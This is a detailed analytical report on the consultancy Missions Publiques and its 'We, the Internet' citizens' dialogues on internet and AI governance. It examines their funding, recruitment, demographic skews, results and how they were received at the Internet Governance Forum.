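# Missions Publiques and its global citizens' dialogues on the internet and AI governance

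## The organisation and the origins of "We, the Internet"

Missions Publiques is a company that designs and runs public deliberations, in which participants receive information, hear different views and weigh reasons before giving an opinion. Yves Mathieu founded it in 1998, and it has offices in Paris, Brussels and Bonn. Public bodies, companies and other organisations pay it to involve ordinary people in their decisions. Since 2017 it has led "We, the Internet", an international project on the future of the internet and who should govern it. The project's largest event, in October 2020, involved about 5,500 people in more than 70 countries. Since 2025 the company has been preparing a larger event on artificial intelligence.

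### The company

On its homepage in autumn 2026, Missions Publiques calls itself a "mission-driven company" and reports over 2,000 citizen dialogues in more than 130 countries since 1998, with over 100,000 participants. A European Commission directory entry, the Joint Research Centre's *Missions publiques*, describes it as a "consulting firm". Missions Publiques' *Bringing Citizens into Policy*, a brochure from about 2022, gave lower totals of 1,250 dialogues and 125 countries, but already reported 100,000 participants. The totals include events that partners organised, and a single climate debate in 2015 accounts for 76 of the countries.

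About twenty people worked for the company at the time of the brochure. Its commissions ranged from a debate on space policy in 22 European countries, for the European Space Agency, to a five-month convention of 80 residents of the Nantes area on the effects of the pandemic. Private clients also use the service. The transport operator Keolis used the results of citizens' debates on driverless vehicles in its strategy, according to a Keolis director on Missions Publiques' older, undated *About us* page.

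That page and the brochure both list Mathieu, Judith Ferrando y Puig and Antoine Vergne as co-directors. Vergne wrote his doctoral thesis on choosing citizens by lot. The 2026 homepage lists no directors, and a more recent biography, the Democracy and Culture Foundation's *Yves Mathieu*, describes him only as founder. It is therefore certain only up to about 2022 that the three were co-directors.

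### Mini-publics, dialogues and polls

Missions Publiques brings together groups of ordinary people, chosen to reflect the diversity of a population, to deliberate on a public question. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. The classic way to choose its members is random selection, or sortition. Organisers then usually fill quotas for age, sex, education and region, because some people accept invitations more readily than others. Random selection keeps the group from consisting mostly of people who already care about the subject. A small group still gives only a rough estimate of what the whole population thinks, since even a perfect random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

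A citizens' assembly is the long form of mini-public. It usually meets over several days, sometimes spread across months, and writes joint recommendations. Missions Publiques helped design and run a prominent one, the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate of 2019–20, in which 150 people worked for nine months on how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% by 2030. They submitted 149 proposals to the environment ministry.

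The company's "citizens' dialogue", the format of We, the Internet, usually takes one day. Participants get a briefing, talk in small groups and then fill in individual questionnaires, which are the same in every country. This makes a dialogue easy to repeat in many places and lets the organisers add up the answers. But participants mostly choose among options that others have written, whereas members of an assembly can draft their own.

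Organisers of dialogues insist that the results are not opinion polls. Bjørn Bedsted, who coordinated the 2015 climate debate, dismissed a GlobeScan poll on the same subject as "completely wrong". World Wide Views' *Strong Public Support for a Paris Agreement* argues that pollsters get shallow answers because they catch people for a few minutes in the middle of their chores. But a poll estimates what the public thinks now, while a dialogue records what a group thinks after a day of information and discussion, so a gap between them does not prove either one mistaken. Stanford University's Deliberative Poll shows how this process changes opinions by asking a random sample the same questions before and after.

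Non-experts can contribute to technical policy without understanding the technology. Choices about data or online speech involve trade-offs, such as between privacy and convenience, that engineering knowledge can't settle, and people who live with the consequences know things about them that specialists may not. In the session that became the Internet Governance Forum's *Towards a Global Citizens Debate on the Digital Future* (2017), Mathieu argued that everyone who negotiates on such subjects professionally has an agenda, while ordinary citizens have none and bring expertise on their own lives. He also thinks an election every five or six years is too weak a link between citizens and those who decide for them.

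Ordinary participants have no employer or campaign to answer to, and that is a real difference. But "no agenda" is too strong, because someone who relies on a free online service has an interest in its staying free. Participants also lack prior knowledge, so they depend heavily on the briefing and the wording of the questions, which gives considerable power to whoever prepares both.

### The Internet Governance Forum

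The project's intended audience was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. Governments, companies, campaign groups, academics and engineers debate there on a more or less equal footing, which people in the field call the multistakeholder approach. The forum cannot make binding decisions, and it published its 2017 conclusions as a set of short texts, the *IGF 2017 Geneva Messages* (2017). One group of attendees that year remarked that everybody is roughly equal at the IGF but that actual decision-making works very differently. The civil-society network APC called it the only global forum where these groups can engage with one another in the same space, but asked for it to become more inclusive and more oriented to outcomes.

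Digital Watch's *IGF 2019 Final Report* (2019) counted 3,679 people at the Berlin meeting and another 2,952 online. But a "stakeholder" in this setting is generally someone with a professional or organised interest in the internet, since few others would give up most of a week to discuss its governance. The people who introduced themselves at Mathieu's 2017 session included a Google vice-president and his chief of staff, staff of ICANN (the body that coordinates domain names), Dutch and Chinese diplomats, a Lebanese telecoms operator and a digital-rights campaigner. There were also some students and several members of a youth group working on copyright reform. *Balanced Information Briefing* (Horejsova, Borg Psaila and colleagues, 2020), the booklet for participants in the 2020 dialogue, said that citizens "from the street" had so far had no part in the discussion.

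In Geneva, Sébastien Bachollet, a member of an ICANN committee that speaks for end users, suggested that his committee and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, might already be filling part of the gap. He also doubted that a "global citizen" exists, because there is no global citizenship. Divina Frau-Meigs, an academic who backed the project, replied that the term "end user" was a trap, because it had led the field to treat people only as consumers. A delegate of New Zealand's internet society gave some of the better evidence for the gap, saying that without input from ordinary citizens the society represented only its members, "who are not a very diverse bunch of people".

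### The climate debate as a model

Mathieu built his pitch in Geneva around an earlier set of citizens' debates. On 6 June 2015, about 100 citizens in each of 76 countries spent a day discussing climate and energy policy in groups of six to eight, according to a report at the time by IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations. They received information before voting on 34 predefined questions, according to the Bonn Sustainability Portal's *UNFCCC*. The debates began in Fiji and moved west through the time zones to Arizona.

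IISD names the Danish Board of Technology Foundation as coordinator of this event, in collaboration with Missions Publiques and France's National Commission for Public Debate, and the three bodies jointly published the results in the Foundation's *World Wide Views on Climate and Energy* (2015). Mathieu told his audience that his company had organised the event, and its brochure calls the company the "initiator", but the other two bodies also deserve credit. We, the Internet took nearly all of its design from this project: a local host in each country, roughly 100 people in the room, the same method and questions everywhere and, in the full version, the same day for everyone.

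The argument for meeting in person also came from this precedent. In Mauritania the participants sat on the ground in a traditional tent, and about a third of them could not read. For those who could not read, the organisers held reading sessions or put audio recordings on phone memory chips. Mathieu said that an online consultation would have missed them, and that visitors to French consultation websites spent less than five minutes giving their views, too little for a subject like net neutrality (the principle that networks treat all traffic equally).

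The results of the 2015 debate had an obvious use, because the secretariat of the UN climate convention had co-initiated it and governments were due to negotiate the Paris Agreement six months later. "We, the Internet" had no equivalent, since the IGF was not negotiating a treaty.

### From Geneva to the pilots

Mathieu used the December 2017 session partly to recruit, asking the audience to join a coalition. The Internet Governance Forum's *Towards a global initiative on the digital future* (2017), a workshop proposal for the same forum, already listed Frau-Meigs as his co-proposer, along with co-organisers from the Council of Europe and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. The plan was to run one pilot per continent in 2018 and a full-scale debate before the 2019 forum, and he invited the audience to imagine hearing from 20,000 people. He then had them try the method, working in groups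 of four for twelve minutes and giving written answers. Several groups warned that some governments might obstruct the debates. One of them added that the authorities might monitor participants, and that it would be hard to find topics specific enough to mean much to policymakers.

Sources date the launch to either 2017 or 2018, probably because the company presented the idea in 2017 and began the public work in 2018. The Paris Peace Forum's *Global Citizens’ Debate on the Future of Internet* (2018) lists four official supporters of the project: the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the Internet Society and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. It describes more than twenty others, including companies, as "about to enter".

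The 2018 round consisted of open-ended discussions in about 12 countries to find out which issues mattered to people. The map of the preliminary rounds in the project leaflet, We, the Internet's *Global Citizens’ Dialogue*, includes Ghana, Uganda, India, the United States, France, Ireland and Italy. Participants in 2018 raised the environment, and the organisers point out in Missions Publiques' *We, the Internet* that the IGF put the environment on its official agenda in 2020. They give no evidence that one led to the other, and many other people were pressing the same subject by then.

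In October 2019 the company tested something closer to the final format. Five groups of about 100 people met in Brazil, Rwanda, Germany, Japan and a camp for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to discuss disinformation, digital identity and internet governance. Missions Publiques describes these as one workshop on each continent, but two of the five were in Asia. Digital Watch's *Global citizens' debate on the future of internet* (2019) gives some of the results. Of those who answered, 53% considered the spread of misinformation a problem for themselves and 86% a problem for the world, and education was the favoured remedy. The refugees were reluctant to put much in writing. This matters because the method relies on identical questionnaires, and a blank or guarded answer in a refugee camp does not mean the same thing as one in Germany.

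The company took these findings to the Berlin IGF that November, where roughly 40 people attended its open forum, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2019). They agreed that the IGF needed citizens' voices, and some objected that well-educated people spread disinformation too. Vergne announced the full-scale dialogue for June 2020, a year later than the Geneva plan. The pandemic then delayed it to October and moved much of it online.

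### Who paid, and who chose the topics

Missions Publiques raised the money for We, the Internet from a coalition of partners and gave the main ones a say in the design; no single client commissioned the project. Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, lists Google, Facebook, the German foreign office, UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the Internet Society, the World Economic Forum and the Wikimedia Foundation among the members of the advisory board. Lynn St. Amour, a former chair of the IGF's advisory group, chaired the board. The European Commission was also a partner. Participedia does not list it as a board member, but *The Pragmatic School of Thought in Open Science* (McCarthy, Mahony et al., 2021), a conference paper with two Missions Publiques employees among its five authors, counts it among the strategic partners who made up the board and a scientific committee.

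According to the organisers' description, quoted by Participedia, the board "gives the main direction of the process, identifies the key topics", decides which controversies to address and supports the work with money and in-kind contributions.

The partners were fairly open about their reasons. In Geneva, Vint Cerf, the Google vice-president in the audience, said that a multinational company benefits from hearing what the public expects of its products. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2020), Simon Kreye of the German foreign office said his ministry had joined because of disinformation, which it saw as a way for states to interfere with each other. Facebook's Erlingur Erlingsson told the same session that his company favoured collaborative approaches to regulation.

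Two of the world's largest internet companies helped to fund a public debate on data, disinformation and AI, and helped to choose its subjects, while the European Union was preparing new rules for online platforms. If the companies influenced the debate, they most likely did so through the choice of questions put to participants. In Geneva in 2017, two groups proposed net neutrality as a topic, and one participant hoped that better-educated users would loosen the hold of big corporations and governments on the internet. Neither subject became a headline topic in 2020. These omissions show how much the choice of topics could leave out, but they are weak evidence of corporate steering, because the organisers had to drop most suggestions and the German government had its own reasons for wanting disinformation on the list.

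The organisers' main safeguard was to have people from outside the company lead the writing of the briefing. They included staff of DiploFoundation, a body that trains diplomats in digital policy, and of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research. The briefing included criticism of the sponsors' industry, such as that social media platforms use personal data to keep people hooked and that companies sometimes invoke investment to fend off regulation. The lead authors were not entirely independent of the project, since DiploFoundation was one of its cooperation partners, and they wrote on topics already chosen. The scientific committee looks like a weaker check, if McCarthy and colleagues are right that the strategic partners filled it as well as the board. The mix of members was probably a stronger one, since Google and Facebook shared the board with UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the Wikimedia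 Foundation, whose interests often differ from theirs.

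## How the 2020 global dialogue was run and who took part

Missions Publiques wrote one script for the October 2020 dialogue, and national partners in more than 70 countries carried it out. These partners, which included universities, youth groups and local chapters of the Internet Society, each recruited their own participants, ran the discussions and sent back the answers. The global result therefore depended on how well they all followed the script.

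### One script for every country

Missions Publiques gave its partners training, written guidelines, videos, briefing texts, questionnaires and a web tool for the results. Some partners, including those in Fiji and Portugal, also received a grant. The company set six recruitment criteria: age, gender, education, occupation, region and internet connection. Partners could add others that mattered locally, such as ethnicity or religion. The company then reviewed each partner's plan for finding a suitable mix of people.

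Most partners combined several recruitment methods, such as contacting people through their own networks, using social media and distributing invitation letters at random. Some sent recruiters into the street. Others worked with telecoms companies to connect people who would otherwise be offline.

The sessions followed a fixed order. Participants watched a short video, and a facilitator explained the main concepts. They then talked in small groups, and at the end each person filled in an anonymous questionnaire. This order appears in *Welcome to the Global Citizens' Dialogue on the future of Internet* (2020), the slides for American participants from the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes, the Arizona State University research centre that led the US dialogue. According to Participedia, the videos presented contrasting views and included interviews with experts and ordinary citizens.

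Groups usually had six to eight members. *The Global Citizens' Dialogue on the Future of the Internet (Fiji)* (Prasad, Nisha and colleagues, 2020) reports groups of five in Fiji. The Fijian facilitators were not experts and could not answer questions on the participants' behalf. The answers went into the web tool during the day.

Groups gave joint answers for some tasks. On disinformation, for example, each group received a grid of three kinds of actor (public bodies, companies and civil society) and six kinds of remedy, such as education, filtering software and new laws, and judged which remedies were urgent and likely to work. Missions Publiques reports these results as percentages of groups, and its dataset covers 3,123 group discussions. The participants would have formed only about 700 to 1,100 groups, so the company must have counted most groups several times, once for each topic.

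### The sessions

Participedia counts nine sessions, but countries divided the material differently. The US version took just over seven hours, without breaks, over two days.

| Session | Main content | Minutes in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Purpose and rules of discussion | 25 |
| Internet and Me | Personal use of the internet, and who makes it work | 55 |
| My Data, Your Data, Our Data | Data as property, labour, a reflection of the person, or infrastructure | 90 |
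| A Strong Digital Public Sphere, part 1 | How people get information and discuss public affairs online | 45 |
| A Strong Digital Public Sphere, part 2 | Disinformation and remedies for it | 50 |
| Exploring and governing artificial intelligence | How machine learning works, its risks, and policy proposals | 90 |
| Internet for and with the Citizens | Who should take part in decisions | 50 |
| National session | A topic chosen by the partner | Not in the US schedule |

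Partners could add national sessions, and those in 24 countries did. Fiji used its session to teach people how to stay safe online. The session on governing AI also seems to have been optional. Participedia lists "Exploring Artificial Intelligence" and "Governing Artificial Intelligence" as separate sessions, and Prasad and colleagues report only on the first.

The AI session covered a lot in 90 minutes. In the US version, participants went through definitions, how a machine-learning model is trained and used, and the main sources of error. They also worked on eleven policy recommendations from UNESCO, a member of the project's advisory board. Even a group that spent the whole session on the recommendations would have had only about eight minutes for each. The slides give each recommendation's aims but no costs or objections, so any counterarguments had to come from the video, the facilitator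 or the participants. Participedia reports that people contributed less on AI than on easier subjects.

The slides also said that AI could solve "only very well defined problems" and gave examples such as e-mail filtering and screening job applicants. Participants therefore gave their views on a much narrower technology than today's chatbots and agents.

### What the pandemic changed

Missions Publiques had planned to hold the citizens' dialogue face to face on 6 June 2020, alongside a separate dialogue for stakeholders, according to McCarthy and colleagues. When the pandemic came, Missions Publiques moved the stakeholder dialogue online and postponed the citizens' dialogue to 10 October. Unlike the 2015 climate debate, which took place on a single day, the citizens' dialogue was held on different dates in different countries. Fiji met on 3 October, Italy on 5 October and the United States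 on 24 and 25 October. When Antoine Vergne presented the first results to the Internet Governance Forum on 4 November, some partners were still preparing to meet in the middle of that month.

The move online probably mattered more than the dates. Vergne told the Internet Governance Forum in 2021 that about half of the dialogues took place online and half in person, with a few mixing the two. Mathieu had argued in 2017 that online consultation misses people without a connection, and some partners worked hard to include them. Raquel Gatto of the Internet Society in Brazil said that some Brazilians travelled for hours, sometimes by boat, to reach a church or public centre with internet access. In Benin, people travelled up to three hours to the venue, according to Missions Publiques' *We will be at IGF 2020* (2020).

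The event was much smaller than its organisers had hoped. In an early leaflet, Missions Publiques announced a dialogue in more than 120 countries. Participedia says the goal was more than 10,000 people in more than 100 countries, and attributes the shortfall to the pandemic. But after the pandemic began, the company promised only "at least 50" dialogues in its session proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, and it comfortably exceeded that number.

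### How many people and countries

Missions Publiques has published three different country totals. Digital Watch's *Global Citizen's Dialogue 'We, the Internet'* (2020) announced in advance that "more than 80" countries were planned. The June stakeholder dialogue had over 200 participants from more than 80 countries, according to Missions Publiques' *Crossed interview*. In November 2020 Vergne said "over 70" for the citizens' dialogue and "more than 80" for the two events together. Missions Publiques' later *Take part in a global citizens assembly* credits the citizens' dialogue alone with 80 countries.

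The figure of 77 countries appears in the American slides and in the company's announcement before the November forum, when some countries had not yet met. It was probably the number signed up at the time. At least one Nordic partner cancelled at the last minute, so "over 70" is the safest total.

Missions Publiques' *What citizens think about the Internet and its future* gave a preliminary total of over 5,000 participants while some dialogues were still under way. The later figure of about 5,500 is close to the 5,708 individual respondents in the final dataset. That is about 75 to 80 people per country, compared with the 100 or so the organisers had planned.

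Each question received between 3,513 and 4,503 answers, so each percentage leaves out between a fifth and nearly two-fifths of the respondents. Some of them may have left early or skipped questions, and some countries may have dropped a session. If the people who left were less interested in the subject than those who stayed, the results overrepresent the views of more interested people.

### Recruitment in Fiji, Portugal and the United States

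The University of Fiji team that organised Fiji's dialogue had two months to recruit participants. They briefed 25 recruiters, who were students, university staff and local residents of different ages, ethnic groups and regions. Each recruiter invited at least three people from different backgrounds and asked them to encourage at least three more, a method called snowball sampling. The team also advertised on the university's website and Facebook page and wrote to religious, cultural and advocacy groups.

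The organisers received 350 completed forms. They chose 120 people by age, area, education, occupation, gender and ethnicity, and called them again two days before the event to remind them. About 100 came to the campus in Lautoka.

Prasad and colleagues found the snowball method very effective for reaching people without internet access, whom online advertising could not have reached. But people tend to invite others like themselves, and many of the Fijian chains began at a university. Selecting by quota can correct the balance of ages or regions only among people who were invited and applied. In *Your Ultimate Toolkit for Recruiting Citizens and Promoting Your Event* (2021), written for a project on disinformation, Missions Publiques advised partners to use snowball sampling only as "a last resort", because it was less effective in ensuring diversity.

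The toolkit recommends contacting 1,500 to 2,000 people and registering 200 to 250 so that 50 to 100 attend. Fiji's organisers received 350 registration forms, well above the recommended number, so they could turn away about two applicants in three and still fill their places.

The partner in Portugal, the University of Lisbon's Institute of Social Sciences, seems to have had less time. It signed its grant agreement on 15 September and began its dialogue on 7 October, according to its report *Global Citizens' Dialogue on the Future of Internet*. It still gathered 86 people online.

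The American organisers aimed for about 100 participants nationwide. Applicants had to be adults living within 50 miles of one of five places: Boston, Phoenix, Waco, Washington or the Triangle area of North Carolina. The consortium took applications online, selected participants for demographic diversity and offered a $75 gift card to those who attended both days. Local partners, mostly museums and universities, each had to supply between 12 and 32 people so that no region would dominate. The payment probably helped attract people who would not have given up a weekend unpaid. But an online application for a video meeting was likely to miss people without internet access, whom the project particularly wanted to reach, and the distance rule excluded most of rural America.

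Partners recruited participants in several ways. Some sent letters at random, but recipients decided for themselves whether to apply. The label "Random Sample", which Participedia's data sheet for the project (cited here as the work of Missions Publiques) gives as the recruitment method, therefore does not fit.

### Age, education and region

Almost two-thirds of the participants were under 35. Participedia reports that 39% were under 25, 26.5% were 25 to 34, 14.4% were 35 to 44 and 8.9% were 45 to 54. Students and school pupils made up 38% of participants. In 2021 Vergne acknowledged an "overrepresentation of youth".

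People under 25 made up 39% of participants but make up only about 15% of the world's adults. Roughly two-fifths of the world's total population is under 25, but most of those people are children. The dialogue was meant to reflect the diversity of each country, yet an average group of 80 people would have included only about seven between 45 and 54.

The balance between the sexes was much better, with 51.9% of participants female, 46.6% male, and the rest choosing "neutral" or "other". The regional spread was fairly even too. Latin America and the Caribbean had 25.1% of participants, Africa 23.4%, Asia and the Pacific 19.4%, Eastern Europe 16.3%, and Western Europe and other states 15.7%. These shares do not match the distribution of the world's population, more than half of which lives in Asia and the Pacific and about 8% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

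The age mix of participants can change the overall result, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 70% of adults under 25 support a proposal and 40% of older adults do. If under-25s are 15% of the adult population, overall support is 0.15 × 70 + 0.85 × 40, or 44.5%. If they are 39% of the participants, the same opinions produce a majority of 0.39 × 70 + 0.61 × 40, or about 52%. The imbalance makes no difference on questions where young and old agree.

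Combining countries has a similar effect. Suppose 80% of participants say yes in a country of 1 million people, and 40% do in a country of 99 million. With 100 participants from each, the pooled result is 60%, but weighting the countries by population gives 40.4%. In the 2020 dialogue, Fiji had about 100 participants, or one for about every 9,000 people. The US organisers hoped to recruit 100, which would have been one for every 3 million-plus people.

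Giving countries similar numbers of places is reasonable for a discussion, since Fiji would otherwise have hardly any participants. The organisers could also give older participants and larger countries more weight when adding up the answers. This would correct the balance of ages and country sizes, but the results would depend heavily on the few older people who came, and weighting could not remove differences between people who volunteer for a day of discussion and those who don't.

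### The evaluation and the organisers' reply

Partners and participants generally liked the dialogue, according to Participedia's summary of the organisers' evaluation. In Fiji, fewer than 2% of participants found the videos and briefing texts hard to understand, and about 85% said they had changed their minds on some topics. These are good signs for the materials, but they come from people who chose to attend and cannot show how the day would have suited others.

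The evaluation also found that young, educated people were generally over-represented, and that partners in multilingual countries other than Canada often worked only in the dominant language. The company had provided videos in local languages, but using one language per country can still leave many people out. The Fijian organisers used English for materials and discussions because they said all Fijians understand it, and some facilitators also spoke iTaukei, Fiji Hindi or Rotuman. But people who follow everyday English may still struggle to argue in it about data rights. Those with more schooling are likely to find this easier, so the language and education problems probably made each other worse.

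The organisers reply that statistical representation was not their only aim. Missions Publiques argues that fruitful discussions and legitimate results require people with different viewpoints and social backgrounds, and points out that every UN regional group had at least 600 participants. It believes the method is strong because it combines individual answers with group conclusions.

This is a good defence of the discussions. A group can hear an argument that only a farmer or pensioner would think of without having the right proportion of either. But it does need some of them, and a gathering of mostly young, educated people has a narrower range of experience as well as the wrong proportions. The defence is much weaker for the percentages the company published after the dialogue. The company presented them as what "citizens in the world think", but they showed what about 4,000 people, mostly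 under 35, thought after a day of discussion.

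## What participants said and where the results went

Missions Publiques announced the first global results on 4 November 2020, before some partners had held their dialogues, so all the global percentages it gave then were preliminary. They probably changed little afterwards, because the make-up of the participants barely changed. Between the preliminary and final counts, the share of women went from 51.2% to 51.9% and the share of people aged 25 to 34 from 26.7% to 26.5%.

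The main results come from Missions Publiques' article on the announcement. The wording of the questions follows the Internet Governance Forum's transcript of the session and the Fijian report by Prasad and colleagues.

| Question, in short | Preliminary global result |
|---|---|
| Is it an opportunity or a threat that society collects and uses more and more data? | 50% equally both; 25% more an opportunity |
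| Who should control the collection, access and use of digital data? | 58% wanted to decide for themselves, including whether to sell their data; 22% wanted a right to access and use data about them; over 15% wanted collection to stop |
| Where do you draw the line on free expression? | 43% wanted control to prevent harm, with the same rules in public and private spaces; 33% wanted control in public spaces only; 19% wanted no restrictions |
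| How exposed to disinformation are you, your country and the rest of the world? | 36% said they were exposed themselves; 57.9% said so of people in their country and 51.9% of people elsewhere |
| At what level should decisions on each topic happen? | Global level for AI (72%), internet governance (66%) and access (64%) |
| Should citizens' dialogues become part of the normal way of making decisions on the internet's future? | 87.1% yes |

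The company's final report followed in December and condensed the findings into five "visions". According to Participedia's summary, participants viewed digitalisation with both reservations and confidence, and thought a data-driven society could bring a positive future. They wanted an inclusive and respectful public sphere online, and felt they knew too little about AI to comment on it.

Missions Publiques says the visions show "what the general public will think in a couple of years from now", but offers no evidence for this forecast. Most of the public never received the briefing or spent a day discussing it, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to reach the same views.

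### Data and disinformation

The most popular answer on data combined personal control with the freedom to sell, so it does not show how many people wanted to sell their data. Other results suggest that many did not see data mainly as property. In the post *Internet governance with and for citizens*, Tazi (2021), the company's communications manager, reports that participants most strongly supported treating data as a human right and a reflection of the person. In Fiji, 45.8% called this the right model.

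Groups ranked education as the most urgent response to disinformation and the one likely to have the most effect. They wanted public bodies to run literacy programmes, and companies to run awareness campaigns and use "positive nudging", meaning prompts that encourage people to share reliable information. Support was especially strong for education by public bodies, which 69% judged urgent and likely to have a large impact. Raquel Gatto, of the Brazilian partner, said people were more sceptical about what companies' education efforts would achieve.

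When asked who should lead the fight against disinformation, 76.6% of participants approved of the technical community, the organisations that run the internet's core infrastructure. On internet policy, 79% backed a role for researchers. Participants could support several actors at once on both questions, so these figures do not show that they preferred either group to the others. Ordinary citizens came fourth on the internet policy question, behind researchers, the technical community and civil society, although the event was meant to bring citizens into decisions.

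Antoine Vergne, who presented the results, described control to prevent harm as the majority view on free speech, but the 43% who chose it were only the largest group. The answers also depended a lot on wording. In Fiji, 16.3% wanted no restrictions when asked where to draw the line on free expression. Yet when asked who should ensure the quality of online content, 52% said that nobody should control it and that people should be free to say what they like. Either many participants held both views or the two questions meant different things to them.

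### Artificial intelligence

In the AI session, participants said which of the eleven UNESCO proposals should have priority. Tazi reports that they favoured responsibility, accountability and privacy, and put ethics last. She concludes that they wanted concrete regulation.

The ranking is hard to interpret because all eleven proposals came from a draft recommendation on the ethics of AI, and five had "ethics" or "ethical" in the title. In the slides for American participants, the proposal on responsibility and privacy included punishing harms and letting people delete their personal data. The proposals labelled "ethics" mostly offered research, teaching and international networks. People who chose remedies over research were not rejecting ethics. In Fiji, 58% thought the United Nations should have to hire ethicists to advise on major decisions about AI, and 44% thought the same of national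 governments.

According to Missions Publiques' *The Global Citizens' Dialogue on Ai & the Metaverse*, a prospectus from about 2023, participants asked for more dialogues because they felt they did not understand AI well enough for an informed discussion. They thought companies and governments had the same problem. Their other main recommendation was that AI governance should leave nobody out and involve citizens.

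This admission weakens the ranking of eleven fairly technical proposals. It matters less for the 72% who wanted decisions on AI made at global level, since people can want countries to act together without knowing how the technology works. The briefing is a bigger problem for that figure. In it, Horejsova and colleagues told participants that the internet "makes AI a global thing" and that a coherent approach, rather than a patchwork of national ones, could help all communities benefit. The passage gave no argument for leaving AI to national governments, so some of the 72% may have accepted the only case they heard.

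The Fijian report gives the most detail on general attitudes. After a video and discussion, 55.3% called AI equally an opportunity and a threat, 20.2% more an opportunity and 18.1% a threat. The report nevertheless concludes that a large proportion of people thought of AI as a threat, based on another question in which 49.5% said AI would widen economic divides and 41.8% worried about dependence on it for decisions. But those items described specific dangers, and someone who sees AI as both good and bad can easily agree with them.

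Participants gave all these answers two years before the release of ChatGPT, about much narrower systems than today's. Their wish for more discussion probably remains more relevant than the policy ranking.

### What changed during the day

Fiji's organisers asked participants at the start and end of the dialogue whether the internet was an opportunity or a threat. The share answering "equally both" rose from 64% to 64.6%, and the share answering "more an opportunity" rose from 20.2% to 26.3%. About 99 people answered, so the first change is one person at most and the second is about six.

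The net change of six people could be a real effect or noise, because the published totals don't show how many people changed their answers in each direction. If six moved to "more an opportunity" and nobody moved away, a result this one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If 16 moved to it and 10 moved away, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 33% of the time.

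This small measured change is consistent with 85% of Fijian participants saying they had changed their minds on some topics. They may have changed their minds about data or disinformation rather than the internet as a whole, or shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. But the 85% figure relies on people's memory of their earlier views, so it is weaker evidence than their answers to the same question before and after the dialogue. Even that comparison lacks a control group of people who did not take part.

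The global figures on learning are all self-reported. After the data session, 66% said they understood data better, 53.9% said they would share less of it and 23.2% said they would carry on as before. After the session on disinformation, 83% said they would be more cautious with information online. The answers about future behaviour are statements of intent from people who had just spent an hour or more hearing about the risks. Showing that their behaviour changed would require asking them again months later, and preferably checking what they did.

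The company's 2023 prospectus goes further and says that 98% of participants "will change their behavior" and feel they grew from the experience. That could be true only if nearly everyone who planned no change in how they share data planned to change something else, and the figure would still measure only intentions.

Self-selection matters most for the finding that 87.1% of respondents wanted citizens' dialogues to become normal. All of them had chosen to attend a dialogue, and the organisers asked them after they had taken part. In Fiji, 84 of 98 people gave exchanging views with fellow citizens as a main reason for coming. The question also didn't mention what dialogues cost or whether governments would have to follow the results. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what the wider public wants, though it strongly suggests that participants enjoyed the day and thought it worthwhile.

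### The June dialogue and the United Nations

The project's most direct route into policy was the separate stakeholder dialogue, which Missions Publiques held in four online sessions of up to three hours each on 5 and 6 June 2020. Participants signed themselves up and talked in English, French or Spanish, in small groups with two facilitators each. The company has reported over 200 participants and, in Tazi's post, 300.

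They discussed three models for cooperation on digital policy. The UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Secretary-General António Guterres had set up in 2018, proposed these in June 2019:

- **IGF Plus** would keep the existing forum and add new parts, such as a "policy incubator" to develop proposals and a help desk.
- **Distributed co-governance** would rely on networks of governments, companies and experts, each developing rules for a particular problem.
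- **A digital commons architecture** would treat parts of the digital world as shared resources, somewhat like the oceans or outer space.

McCarthy and colleagues report broad agreement on reforms. Participants wanted legislators, small companies and citizens to have a larger role in the IGF, and they wanted more money to help people from poorer countries attend. They asked for open decision-making, rotating posts in the secretariat and no new forums unless these improved coordination. Sixty percent wanted to increase the IGF's trust fund. Participants also wanted large companies to pay more, but worried about the influence this might give those companies. "Keep it simple" came up several times, though participants said little about how to simplify the system.

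Less than half of those who took part, 97 people, answered the survey afterwards. The study's percentages for the sex and age of "participants" correspond to whole numbers of people out of 97 (39.2% women is 38 people), so they must describe those who replied. Of these, 92% said they would take part again or recommend such a dialogue to others. As in October, the most satisfied people were probably the most likely to reply.

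Germany then took the results to the UN. Its foreign office approved and distributed the dialogue's report. Germany and the United Arab Emirates were also preparing an options paper for the Secretary-General on the future of digital cooperation. McCarthy and colleagues, two of whom worked for Missions Publiques, describe the dialogue as one of many contributions the German government collected.

In November, Vergne showed an IGF audience the headings of the dialogue's recommendations beside those of the options paper and asked them to guess which was which. He called the likeness "one of the proofs" that such discussions are valuable to global governance. The comparison shows that the dialogue produced advice officials could recognise as sensible, but not that the advice influenced them, because both groups were assessing the same three models and calls for inclusion, coordination and funding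 were common in the field. An idea that appeared first in the dialogue and then in a later draft of the paper would be better evidence of influence.

Missions Publiques makes the stronger claim in its 2023 prospectus that the Secretary-General's office incorporated the dialogue's results into the UN's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. This is very unlikely, because the Roadmap's text is dated 29 May 2020, a week before the stakeholder dialogue and more than four months before the citizens' dialogue. McCarthy and colleagues say that the results were "well aligned" with the Roadmap and would feed into the process around it. That is more plausible, since work on the Roadmap's proposals continued after its publication.

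### The reception at the Internet Governance Forum

The company presented the citizens' results in a one-hour online session at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). It was one of 275 sessions that year, and one of 27 open forums. Geneva Internet Platform's *#IGF2020* (2020) remarked that no news agency had reported on the forum that week and that few people beyond its regular followers paid attention to it.

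Most of the speakers represented organisations that had supported or helped to run the project. They praised it warmly, and each found support for views they already held.

Vint Cerf of Google said users should know what data a service needs and what happens to it. He thought constant requests for permission would drive people crazy and preferred letting them set their preferences in advance. In Missions Publiques' article, he also infers from the 58% result that many people do not want direct control over every use of their data. The forum's transcript does not contain this inference, and the figures give it little support, because the other 42% included more than 15% who wanted data collection to stop, which is a stronger demand than control.

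Erlingur Erlingsson of Facebook welcomed participants' support for involving many kinds of organisation in decisions. He said they wanted companies to take part without leading, and that this fitted Facebook's own approach.

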